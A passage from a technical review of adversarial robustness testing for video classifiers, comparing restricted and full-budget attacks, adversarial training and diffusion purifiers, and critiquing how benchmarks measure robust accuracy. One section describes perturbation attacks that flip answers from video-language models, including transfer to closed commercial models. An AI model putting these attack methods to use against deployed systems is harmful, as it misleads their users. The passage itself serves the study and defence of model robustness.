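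With noise, the attack fooled C3D, SlowFast, TSM and TSN (which combines predictions from sampled frames) on 84% to 100% of videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51. It needed fewer queries than AstFocus, an earlier attack of the same type, in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but AstFocus had a higher success rate in five of them. Choosing frames as well as patches made the average change per pixel about 17% smaller than choosing patches alone.

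That average can hide large local changes, because most pixels stay the same. If an attack changes 5% of the values by 20 brightness levels each, the average change is 1 level. The perturbation sizes for C3D on HMDB-51 are identical to those for TSM for all three types of distortion, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Ramesh Babu and colleagues did not compare their attack with PGD.

Other recent attacks try to make neighbouring frames look unrelated to the model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) attacks large pretrained video models without knowing what task they will later perform. It therefore can't use a classification loss, and one of its terms instead measures how much the model's features differ between consecutive frames:

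L = average over t of (1 − cos(z_t, z_{t+1}))

Here z_t is the model's feature vector for frame t, and the goal of the attack is to make L large. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) applies attacks on temporal coherence to models that describe driving scenes in words. These models don't choose from a fixed list of labels, so the paper measures success by how much the meaning of the description changes.

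### Do these attacks find anything that PGD misses?

A single-frame perturbation or a flicker that changes pixel values by at most 8/255 is also within an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the whole clip. PGD could in principle find either, along with many perturbations that the restricted attacks can't use. True robust accuracy under a restricted attack can therefore never be lower than under the full budget.

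*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* tested undefended models on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that every model had classified correctly. The table gives the models' accuracy after each attack, which roughly indicates how much the restrictions weaken the attacks.

| Attack | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM on the whole clip, 4/255 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
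| Each frame attacked separately | 1.0% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| Same perturbation on every frame | 17.9% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 8.3% |
| One frame | 0.4% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| Flickering | 29.3% | 36.1% | 31.9% | 36.7% |

Forcing the perturbation to stay the same over time made the attack clearly weaker. The one-frame attack seems to lose almost no strength, but it probably had a larger budget. In *Just One Moment*, the one-frame attack at a budget of 4/255 left I3D correct on about 5% of clips, and only budgets of 8/255 or more reduced this to 1% or less.

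A weaker attack is still worth running when masked gradients or a bad step size could make PGD miss a perturbation that a search over 270 offsets finds easily. If that perturbation is within the budget, it lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. A universal flicker of 51/255 exceeds a budget of 8/255, so it can't count towards a result at that budget.

The restriction may also better match what a real attacker can do. Someone who controls the lighting in a room can't change individual pixels, so robust accuracy under PGD would understate the model's robustness to that threat. The restricted attack measures this robustness directly, although the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

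Another reason is that a restricted perturbation may survive a defence that destroys PGD's. When frames were shuffled as a defence, SlowFast, like I3D, was less accurate under flickering (80.4%) than under I-FGSM (89.1%), even though flickering was much the weaker attack without the defence. Flickering applies the same offset across a whole frame, so moving that offset to a different frame can't misalign it with the picture.

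Temporal translation searches the same budget as PGD without this restriction, but it follows a different gradient, so either attack could be stronger. Jiang and colleagues ran both for ten steps at 4/255 on two undefended models and two datasets. Accuracy averaged 6.5% under PGD and 6.7% under temporal translation, even though temporal translation normally uses far more computation.

When frames were shuffled before reaching a non-local network on UCF-101, however, accuracy was 84.1% under a grey-box PGD attack and 12.9% under a grey-box temporal translation attack. Temporal translation looks for perturbations that work at several time shifts, which also makes them more robust to frame shuffling.

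Adaptive PGD also brought accuracy down to 12.9%, so PGD could exploit the weakness, and only the grey-box test failed to reveal it. A tester who can run a good adaptive attack may learn little more from temporal translation. Temporal translation is most useful when the defence is unknown or hard to attack directly, or when the attacker has no access to the model. In a black-box test at 16/255, Jiang and colleagues combined it with momentum and transferred perturbations between the non-local network and SlowFast. Average accuracy without a defence was 32.3%.

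Common test suites may leave out all of these attacks. The 14 attacks that Plinskiy and colleagues provide include some made for video, such as StyleFool, which changes a video's visual style, but none of the sparse, frame-saliency, one-frame, flickering or temporal-translation attacks.

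## Testing plain and adversarially trained video classifiers

Undefended video classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD or I-FGSM at the usual budget of 8/255. Adversarial training restores part of it but lowers clean accuracy. How much it seems to restore depends heavily on which attack is used to test the model.

### Undefended models in VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of undefended models. They published results for 19 of VCR-Bench's 30 classifiers, tested on 100 randomly chosen videos from Kinetics-400. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, 20 steps of I-FGSM flipped 93% of the correct predictions and left an average robust accuracy of 5.2%. Adding momentum, so that each step keeps part of the previous step's direction, weakened the attack slightly, and average robust accuracy was 7.8%.

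The results for individual models average over all the attacks. The table shows ten of the 19.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% |
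| TSM with non-local layers | 62.6% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| C2D | 66.9% | 69.2% | 20.6% |
| ActionCLIP | 66.9% | 72.4% | 18.5% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

These averages are far above 5.2% because some of the attacks hardly work. Of the seven attacks the paper tests on undefended models, two left robust accuracies of 65% and 67%. Those two contribute 19 points to the seven-attack average of 24%, while the other five left only 7% on average. If the model table weights the same seven attacks equally, then even if the two weak ones changed no predictions, TAdaFormer would have kept about 25% under the other five, compared with about 3% for UniFormerV2. The weak attacks therefore probably account for most of UniFormerV2's 27%, but they don't fully explain TAdaFormer's lead.

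Plinskiy and colleagues argue that robustness depends less on whether a model is convolutional or a transformer than on how it combines evidence across frames. They credit TAdaFormer's score to how it adapts its processing over time. Their closest comparisons give this idea mixed support. TSM is essentially TSN with features shifted between neighbouring frames, yet the two have almost the same robust accuracy. TSM with added non-local layers, which let distant frames interact, scores six points lower than TSM alone. Adding temporal processing therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and nobody has tested TAdaFormer with only its temporal part changed.

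The other explanation is that attacks on TAdaFormer ran out of steps. The step count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because attacks on ActionCLIP used all 20 steps on average and still left it with the second-lowest robust accuracy of the 19 models. A longer run would be more informative. At the speed Plinskiy and colleagues measured, running 100 steps on all 100 videos would take less than five hours for TAdaFormer.

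The results table also lists the attacks as "targeted" but doesn't show how the target labels were chosen. If the attacks were targeted, untargeted attacks would probably give lower robust accuracies.

### What 100 videos can show

With 100 videos, a robust accuracy of 25% under a single attack has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. All the models except TAdaFormer at the top and R(2+1)D at the bottom score between 18.5% and 28.6%, so chance could explain much of the ranking. Even TAdaFormer's 12-point lead over VideoMAEv2 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples.

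That calculation is too cautious, because the models are tested on the same videos and an average over several attacks varies less than a single pass or fail. VCR-Bench logs the outcome for each video, so anyone who reruns it can compare two models video by video. Using about 800 videos would also help by reducing the margin to three points, but each attack would then take half an hour for TimeSformer and eight hours for ONE-PEACE.

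The runs may not all have used the same 100 videos. Clean accuracy on 100 videos has to be a whole-number percentage, but none of the 19 published values is. The robust accuracies and success rates also imply a clean accuracy of about 74% for six of the seven attacks and 54% for the other. That attack appears to be the strongest because its robust accuracy is only 3.8%, but its success rate is 93.0%, the same as I-FGSM's. It probably ran on different videos or weaker models.

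The attack list omits the CW attack and three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, all but Square Attack. This matters little for most undefended models, because I-FGSM already brings their accuracy close to zero. It matters more for TAdaFormer, whose lead might shrink under a different loss or an automatic step size.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean clips small. Adversarial training uses the worst loss within a budget instead:

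min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Nobody can solve the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by running PGD against the current weights on a batch of clips. Training then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked clips, and repeats both steps. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven rounds of backpropagation instead of one.

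In the earlier archery example, the attack raised the loss from 0.13 to 0.99. Cross-entropy pushes the true class's logit up with a strength equal to one minus that class's probability. This strength is 0.12 for the clean clip and 0.63 for the attacked one, so the attacked clip changes the network about five times as strongly.

Kinfu and Vidal found on UCF-101 that a stronger attack during training does not always give a more robust model. The adversarial training formula seems to imply that it would, because a weak attack underestimates the inner maximum. They trained the same network in several ways and tested each version with PGD, using their formula for the best step size. Budgets and step sizes in the table are in 255ths.

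| Training | Clean | PGD at 4 | PGD at 8 | PGD at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Budget 8, step 1.8 (strongest attack) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Budget 8, step 0.9 | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Budget 8, step 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| Budget 4, step 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| Budget 12, step 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% |
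| Budget chosen adaptively from 0 to 12 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |
| Budget falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

At a test budget of 8/255, the network trained on the strongest attack had 13.9% robust accuracy, while the one trained on a coarser attack with a step size of 8 had 23.3%. The first network classified only 28.8% of clean clips correctly, but it kept 48% of those correct predictions under attack, compared with 36% for the second. Training on the strongest attack therefore made predictions more stable, and the network's robust accuracy was low mainly because it recognised actions poorly even in clean clips.

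The rising budget fits this reading. It starts with clean clips and reaches 12/255 only at the end, which gives the network time to learn the actions first. The network trained this way also kept 48% of its correct predictions at 8/255, but with more than twice the clean accuracy. The falling budget did much worse, perhaps because it began with the hardest clips and ended with clean ones, so the network lost some of its robustness. The adaptive method, which chooses larger budgets more often when they cause a larger share of the total loss, came second at 8/255 and 12/255.

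Kinfu and Vidal also conclude that training on a smaller budget than the one used in the test gives a more robust model, but their table hardly supports this. At a test budget of 8/255, the network trained at 4/255 kept 19.9% accuracy and the one trained at 8/255 kept 23.3%. At a test budget of 12/255, training at 8/255 and at 12/255 gave almost the same result.

With 3,783 test videos, the margin of error for a robust accuracy of 29% is about 1.4 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the advantage of the rising budget. A second training run could still give a somewhat different figure. The network also overfitted, as the gap between its accuracy on training and validation videos widened while the budget rose. UCF-101's 9,537 training videos contain many near-duplicates, so more varied data might help as much as a better schedule.

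### Faster training with a single attack step

PGD training is slow on video, and Wang and colleagues set out to speed it up. Their method, VFAT-WS, attacks each training clip with a single gradient step. This is risky, because a network can learn to resist one-step attacks while staying vulnerable to longer ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. VFAT-WS tries to prevent it by altering the clips before attacking them:

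1. Blur each frame to separate its coarse content from its fine detail.
2. Shift the fine detail by several frames and add it back to the original coarse content. This gives a weakly altered clip.
3. Make a strongly altered clip with more blur and a longer shift, and mix in fine detail from other videos.
4. Add random noise to both clips and attack each with one gradient step.
5. Train the network to label the weakly altered clip correctly with and without the attack, and to give similar class probabilities for the attacked and unattacked versions.

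Wang and colleagues reason that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in fine detail, while the action is visible in the coarse content. When the detail no longer matches the frame, the network should rely on it less. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, a 3D ResNet-18 kept about 1% accuracy after ordinary training and 4.7% with the weak alteration alone. One-step adversarial training gave about 20%, adding the weak alteration raised this to 27%, and the full method reached 32%. Most of the robustness came from training on attacked clips, but the alterations also clearly helped.

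On UCF-101, PGD training of a 3D ResNet-18 took 102 minutes and VFAT-WS took 40. For a Video Swin Transformer, the times were 372 and 115 minutes. VFAT-WS was therefore about two and a half to three times as fast as plain PGD training. The speed-up of "nearly 490%" given in the abstract is relative to OUD, a slower defence that adds a network for restoring features.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

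Wang and colleagues tested every network with both PGD and AutoAttack, so their results are the best evidence of how much the two attacks can differ on video. The table shows results for their largest perturbation budget, 16/255.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 3D ResNet-18 | PGD | 42.5% | 38.2% | 24.5% |
| UCF-101, 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 41.0% | 31.3% |
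| UCF-101, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | PGD | 40.0% | 33.1% | 16.7% |
| UCF-101, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 44.2% | 43.4% | 37.6% |
| UCF-101, Video Swin | PGD | 40.2% | 39.3% | 22.1% |
| UCF-101, Video Swin | VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 41.2% | 37.3% |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNet-18 | PGD | 15.7% | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 36.9% | 28.5% | 25.4% |

On the first network, PGD lowered accuracy by four points and AutoAttack by 18. AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network for small photographs by only three points. The 14-point gap between the attacks on the first network suggests that the PGD run on video was weak.

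The effect of the budget supports the same conclusion. When the budget rose from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell only from 39.8% to 38.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. A small fixed step size would explain this, since PGD could then use little of the extra budget. The paper doesn't report PGD's step size or number of steps, so this explanation is a guess.

How much a defence appears to help also depends on the attack. On the 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS beats PGD training by 2.8 points under PGD and by 6.8 points under AutoAttack, so testing with only PGD, the weaker attack, would have understated the improvement in this case.

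Even the AutoAttack results may overstate robustness. With VFAT-WS, the 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 kept 85% of its correct predictions at 16/255. The image classifier that led the older RobustBench ranking kept 76% at half that budget, on a task with only ten classes. Kinfu and Vidal's best adversarially trained network, without any purifier, kept 28% at 15/255 under PGD alone. VFAT-WS might be that much better, but one-step training can also mask gradients, and AutoAttack's default settings come from work on images. Testing at larger budgets until accuracy reaches zero and running Square Attack for longer would help settle this.

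Wang and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18 reached only 51.1% clean accuracy on UCF-101 with ordinary training, compared with 92.3% for Kinfu and Vidal's pretrained network. A defence that helps a weak classifier may not help a strong one by the same amount.

### When accuracy rises under attack

On HMDB-51, the 3D ResNet-18 with PGD training had 15.7% accuracy on clean clips and 26.4% under PGD at 10/255. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,355 clips, of which the network classified 213 correctly without the attack and 358 with it. The difference of 145 clips is too large to be sampling error, and a worst-case measure of accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on clean clips.

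This happened repeatedly. On HMDB-51, accuracy under PGD exceeded clean accuracy for all three networks at all four budgets, with PGD training and with the two other multi-step methods in the comparison. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below clean accuracy on the same networks. Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

One candidate is an effect that *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found in image classifiers and called label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The paper recommends testing such networks with one-step attacks that don't use the true label directly.

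That precaution may not be enough, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported the same rise even when the attack didn't use the true label. In networks trained on one-step attacks, a small move in the attack direction could lower the loss instead of raising it, so the attack helped the classifier.

However, label leaking fits the HMDB-51 results poorly because it normally affects networks trained on one-step attacks. The multi-step methods show the rise, but VFAT-WS, which uses one step, doesn't. Leaking could still contribute if the multi-step attacks used so few and such large steps that they behaved much like FGSM.

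A likelier explanation is that networks trained mainly on attacked clips adapted to perturbations and did worse on clean clips, which were unlike most of their training data. Clean accuracy on HMDB-51 was 37.9% with ordinary training, 36.9% with VFAT-WS, which also trains on unattacked clips, and 15.7% with PGD training. If so, the strange result comes as much from unusually low clean accuracy as from high accuracy under attack.

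Kinfu and Vidal report a similar case, in which they trained a classifier on several types of attack together with a network that cleans clips before classification. On 100 videos, its accuracy was 79.3% on clean clips but higher, between 81.9% and 86.6%, under the types of attack used in training. Under flickering, which wasn't used in training, accuracy was 58.1%. The classifier seems to have adapted to particular perturbations.

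Batch normalisation could add to the problem, because averages stored from attacked clips during training suit clean clips less well. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Video Swin also shows the rise and normally uses layer normalisation, which stores no such averages.

A simple experiment would distinguish label leaking from general adaptation to perturbed clips. For each archery clip, the tester computes the perturbation as if the true label were golf. A network that uses perturbations to infer labels should predict golf more often. If it has only adapted to perturbed clips, its accuracy on archery should still rise.

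Whatever the cause, a clip should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both before the attack and under every attack. By that standard, the HMDB-51 network's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 10.6%, its accuracy under AutoAttack, rather than the 24.4% measured under PGD.

### Video-language models as classifiers

Video-language models answer questions about a video in words. They can act as classifiers if the prompt lists the possible actions and asks for the best match. Recent tests of their robustness have produced very different results.

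Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, tested the multimodal language models VideoLLaMA 2 and VITA 1.5 on 50 Kinetics classes. PGD changed fewer than 2% of the models' correct answers to incorrect ones. The same attack reduced the accuracy of CAV-MAE, a conventional audio-visual classifier, from 82.3% to 31.4%. They conclude that the language models are robust and suggest that the models' complexity makes them hard to attack.

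The attack settings give good reason to doubt the results. The budget was 0.01, or about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. PGD took ten steps and multiplied the raw gradient by 0.5 instead of using its sign. With a gradient of 0.0001 per value, ten steps would change each value by only a twentieth of the budget. Gradients were evidently large enough for the attack to work on CAV-MAE, but they may have been much smaller after passing through a seven-billion-parameter language model. In some tests, PGD did less damage than FGSM, which is a standard warning sign of an unreliable robustness test.

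The attack table lists the clean accuracy of the fine-tuned version of VITA as 84.3%, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure as the model's accuracy without sound. With sound, its accuracy on unattacked videos was 83.6%, the same as the figure reported under FGSM. If the attacked videos kept their sound, FGSM may have had no effect, and the 84.1% accuracy under PGD would be higher than the clean accuracy.

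In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked only selected frames of 100 clips, with a budget of 16/255 and a method designed to transfer between models. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of three points to a loss of eight. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 52% to 54% and GPT-4o fell from 69% to 64%, but with 100 clips, changes of this size could be due to chance. The benchmark ranks Video-ChatGPT first on this test, although the model got only one clip right both before and after the attack. It ranks first because the score also averages in precision, which happened to rise from 15% to 33%.

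A stronger attack gives a very different picture. Many video-language models use a publicly available video encoder, and *From Pretrain to Pain* attacks that encoder without using the rest of the model. At 8/255 and 20 steps, its attack flipped 57% to 76% of correct answers on an action recognition task with multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Correct before attack | Flipped | Correct after attack |
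|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaVA | 32 | 23 (72%) | 9 |
| VideoChat2 | 56 | 32 (57%) | 24 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 71 | 54 (76%) | 17 |

The paper reports only percentages, but they match these counts if each model answered questions about 100 videos. In that case, VideoLLaVA's 72% is based on only 32 answers and has a margin of error of about 16 points. With four options per question, guessing would give about 25 correct answers, so many of VideoLLaVA's 32 may have been lucky guesses that any disturbance could change. LLaVA-NeXT's result is more convincing because that model started well above chance.

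The attack also worked on closed models, whose encoders the attacker couldn't inspect. Perturbations at 16/255, computed on the open encoder SigLIP, flipped 48.8% of the correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% of those from GPT-5 mini. Success rates below 2% in a white-box test are therefore probably due more to the small budget and a badly tuned attack than to the robustness of video-language models.

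## Testing video classifiers protected by purification

A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can protect a model already in use. Purifiers for video often seem to restore most of the accuracy lost to PGD and CW, but most of those results come from grey-box attacks. Accuracy usually falls sharply once the attacker takes the purifier into account.

### What a grey-box attack measures

In a grey-box test, the tester computes a perturbation δ on the classifier f alone, then evaluates it on the defended model f(g(x + δ)), where g is the purifier. This is a transfer test that shows whether the purifier removes perturbations computed without it, but an attacker who knows about the purifier has no reason to use those.

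An example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a pixel has the same original value in two neighbouring frames, and its value changes by a in the first frame and b in the second, each by up to 4 brightness levels. The margin is 0.3 + 0.3a − 0.2b. The purifier replaces both values with their average, as a simple temporal filter would.

| Attack | a | b | Margin without purifier | Margin with purifier |
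|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | −4 | +4 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Adaptive | −4 | −4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The grey-box perturbation does far more damage than the adaptive one to the classifier without the purifier, but averaging cancels it completely, so the defence looks perfect. The adaptive perturbation moves both values the same way, so it passes through the purifier unchanged and changes the predicted label.

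The full CW attack with κ = 0 is even less informative as a grey-box test, because its perturbations are easy to undo. A tester can make CW adaptive by computing the margin on the purified clip, which requires running the purifier at every iteration.

### Four purifiers for video

Temporal shuffling, the simplest of the four, randomly reorders the frames, so each frame's perturbation ends up in a position it wasn't made for.

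DiffPure comes from work on images. It first mixes the input with random noise:

noisy clip = √ᾱ · clip + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

A diffusion model then removes the noise over many steps. With a smaller ᾱ, the noise masks more of the perturbation, but also more of the video. The DDPM version adds fresh noise during denoising, while the DDIM version can denoise without it.

VideoPure, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, runs the denoising process backwards to turn the clip into a noisy version, which keeps more of the clip's structure than adding random noise would. It then denoises the clip, adjusting the result of each step to remove the perturbation and keep the frames consistent with each other. The classifier labels these intermediate results, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

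*FMVP* (2026) replaces a random selection of pixel values with noise and fills them in again. In training, it keeps between 20% and 60% of the values. A network learns to predict v, the direction from the masked clip to the clean one, and purification follows that direction in about ten steps:

clip ← clip + v / 10

A second training loss gives the most weight to coarse shapes and little to fine detail, which, according to the paper, should contain most of the perturbation. The version that does best against adaptive attacks is trained on clean clips with added noise, not on attacked clips.

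### BPDA and EOT on video

Adaptive PGD uses the same steps and projection as before, but computes the gradient of the loss on f(g(x + δ)). If the purifier is differentiable, the software can backpropagate through it automatically.

When that is impossible or takes too much memory, the tester can fall back on BPDA, which leaves the purifier out of the backward pass. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, BPDA assumes that purification brings attacked inputs close to clean data. In the two-frame example, BPDA would fail because it would use the classifier's own gradient, lower a and raise b, and so reproduce the useless grey-box perturbation. A defence may therefore withstand BPDA only because the approximation fits it poorly.

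If the purifier is random, EOT averages the gradient over N draws r:

gradient ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(f(g(x + δ; rᵢ)), y)

Jiang and colleagues measured what these changes do on UCF-101, using a non-local network and an L∞ budget of 4/255:

| Defence | Grey-box PGD | PGD with BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shuffling | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure-DDPM | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% |

Under grey-box PGD, the two defences look almost equally good. With EOT, the classifier still labels about six of the 101 clips correctly when protected by shuffling, and about 40 when protected by DiffPure. Shuffling is easy to defeat because it leaves the contents of each frame intact. A tester who knows the order used in one draw can return each frame's gradient to its original place exactly, so the only remaining obstacle is that the order changes between draws.

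DiffPure loses another 33 points when the attack averages over its randomness. The 39.6% is still only an upper bound, and the number of draws affects how tight it is. Suppose that, for each pixel value, the gradient varies between draws by five times its average size, and that this variation follows a normal distribution. PGD uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, which gives these results:

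| Draws per step | Values that move the right way | Net progress, compared with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 35% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 128 | 99% | 98% |

With few draws, PGD can still make progress by taking more steps. An attack with few draws and few steps may stop long before it finds perturbations that work.

### Attacks designed for diffusion purifiers

A diffusion purifier runs a deep network many times in a row. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) identifies three obstacles this creates for PGD: gradients can vanish or explode over thousands of layers, storing every layer's output takes too much memory, and the random noise makes the gradients unstable.

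DiffAttack solves the memory problem by storing only the intermediate images, one per denoising step. To compute the gradient, it works backward through the steps, recomputing one at a time, passing the gradient through it and discarding the recomputed values. Memory use stays almost constant however many steps the purifier takes. On a 48-gigabyte graphics card with 16 small photographs at a time, DiffAttack reached 1,000 steps, while an earlier method that kept everything in memory could not reach 30.

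To counter vanishing gradients, DiffAttack adds a second term to the loss. Write x_t for the noisy image on the way into the noise and x′_t for the corresponding image on the way out. The attack maximises

classification loss + λ · average distance between x_t and x′_t

The second term gives the attack a signal at many points along the chain instead of only at the end. It pushes the purifier to rebuild the image badly, which makes a wrong label more likely.

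Kang and colleagues compared several attacks on DiffPure, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 82.8% |
| BPDA | 78.1% |
| Adjoint method (approximate gradients through the purifier) | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% |

DiffPure's own evaluation used the adjoint method as its adaptive attack, so it overstated robust accuracy by at least 24 points. Square Attack was the weakest attack, which means a gradient-free attack can't be relied on to reveal the weakness of a purifier with masked gradients.

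The added loss may not be why DiffAttack lowers robust accuracy, though. *ADBM*, a 2024 paper on another purifier, attacked DiffPure with ordinary PGD, using exact gradients and many EOT draws. Robust accuracy fell to 45.8%, almost the same as under DiffAttack.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws can weaken an attack. Suppose that raising a pixel value lowers the margin in half of the draws and increases it by the same amount in the other half. The average gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged, although moving it either way would fool the model in half of the draws. DiffHammer concentrates on the draws in which the model is easiest to fool. It also purifies the clip several times during the attack to check how often the label is wrong. *DiffHammer* reports that the attack works within 10 to 30 iterations.

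### When the adaptive attack has a bug

Exact gradients are hard to implement, and mistakes make the defence look stronger than it is. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak* (2025), found errors in earlier attack code for diffusion purifiers. Some programs recomputed the denoising steps at slightly different diffusion times because of rounding. Others did not reuse the random draws from the forward pass. The earlier attacks also used few EOT draws because their code purified one copy at a time.

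The attacks on DiffPure were repeated with corrected gradients, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. In the first two columns, an image counted as robust only if the model labelled all ten purified copies correctly.

| Attack | Earlier code, all ten correct | Corrected code, all ten correct | Corrected code, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 36.9% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% | 39.5% |
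| DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% | 38.3% |

BPDA left 32.8% accuracy on the strict measure. This should have been a warning, because it means the earlier attack, with supposedly exact gradients, was weaker than one that ignored the purifier's gradient. The first row also changes from PGD to AutoAttack, so better gradients may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack and DiffHammer give no advantage once the gradients are computed correctly. The majority-vote column supports this for DiffPure, and on a larger photograph dataset DiffAttack did nine points worse than the plain attack. They attribute the differences in the strict column to chance, but DiffHammer's lead there is seven points, or 18 images, which is more than chance would usually produce. DiffHammer may therefore still help when the attacker needs only one wrong label out of ten.

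Kassis and colleagues found the most serious error in tests of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software switches off by default. The published attack therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives and required all 128 purified copies to be classified correctly, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell from 92.7% to 2.7%. Even with a majority vote, it was only 25.8%.

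### How many times to purify each clip

A random purifier can give the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. Robust accuracy then depends on how many runs the tester makes and how they count. Here are three ways to score a clip, assuming independent runs:

| Chance that one run is right | One run is right | All ten runs are right | At least six of ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
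| 90% | 90% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.01% | 17% |

Requiring all ten runs to be right suits a system that lets an attacker upload the same clip repeatedly. If the attacker gets only one attempt, a single run is appropriate, though the tester still needs many runs to estimate how likely that attempt is to succeed for a particular clip. The last column describes a different defence, which purifies every clip ten times and takes a vote, so it needs ten times as much computation when deployed.

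Results from different columns can't be compared. For example, a fall from 39.5% to 17.2% can come entirely from stricter scoring.

### FMVP under DiffHammer

The *FMVP* experiments include DiffHammer as well as grey-box PGD and CW. The table averages results on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. As before, the figures are the share of fooled clips, not of all clips, that the defence restored.

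| Defence | C3D, grey-box PGD | C3D, DiffHammer | I3D, DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVP, trained on noise | 83.5% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| FlowPure | 79.0% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| DiffPure-DDIM | 78.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| DiffPure-DDPM | 72.5% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Temporal shuffling | 72.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Defence patterns | 53.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

Grey-box results don't reliably show even how the defences rank. Defence patterns came last by a wide margin under grey-box PGD but second under DiffHammer. DiffHammer might be a weak attack on them, since it targets diffusion purifiers. A fixed pattern adds no randomness and doesn't block the gradient, so plain adaptive PGD would be a natural test.

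FMVP lost more than 50 points but stayed well ahead of the other defences. Its masking seems to matter more than its frequency loss. Under DiffHammer, FMVP restored 24% of clips with masking alone, 16% with the frequency loss alone and 32% with both.

FMVP could do worse against a stronger attack. DiffHammer ran for 50 iterations with a step size of 0.007 (1.8/255), almost exactly the value that Kinfu and Vidal's formula gives. But it averaged only five random draws per iteration, although FMVP picks a new random mask for every purification. To save memory, the attack also computed its gradients on a purifier with four purification steps, while the final test used ten. It was therefore optimising against a different purifier from the one tested, so it shared part of the weakness of a grey-box attack.

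The definition of robust accuracy is also awkward here. An adaptive attack tries to make the classifier mislabel the purified clip, and the classifier may still label the unpurified clip correctly. Counting how many clips the purifier restores, out of those that fooled the classifier without it, could therefore miss some of the attack's successes.

### VideoPure fails the standard checks

VideoPure's published results are the best of the four purifiers, but also the strangest. On UCF-101, it kept 94.1% accuracy under grey-box PGD and 100% under adaptive PGD. Accuracy stayed at 100% when Jiang and colleagues raised the adaptive attack's budget from 4/255 to 16/255. AutoAttack, which they ran on 30 clips, lowered accuracy to 73.3%.

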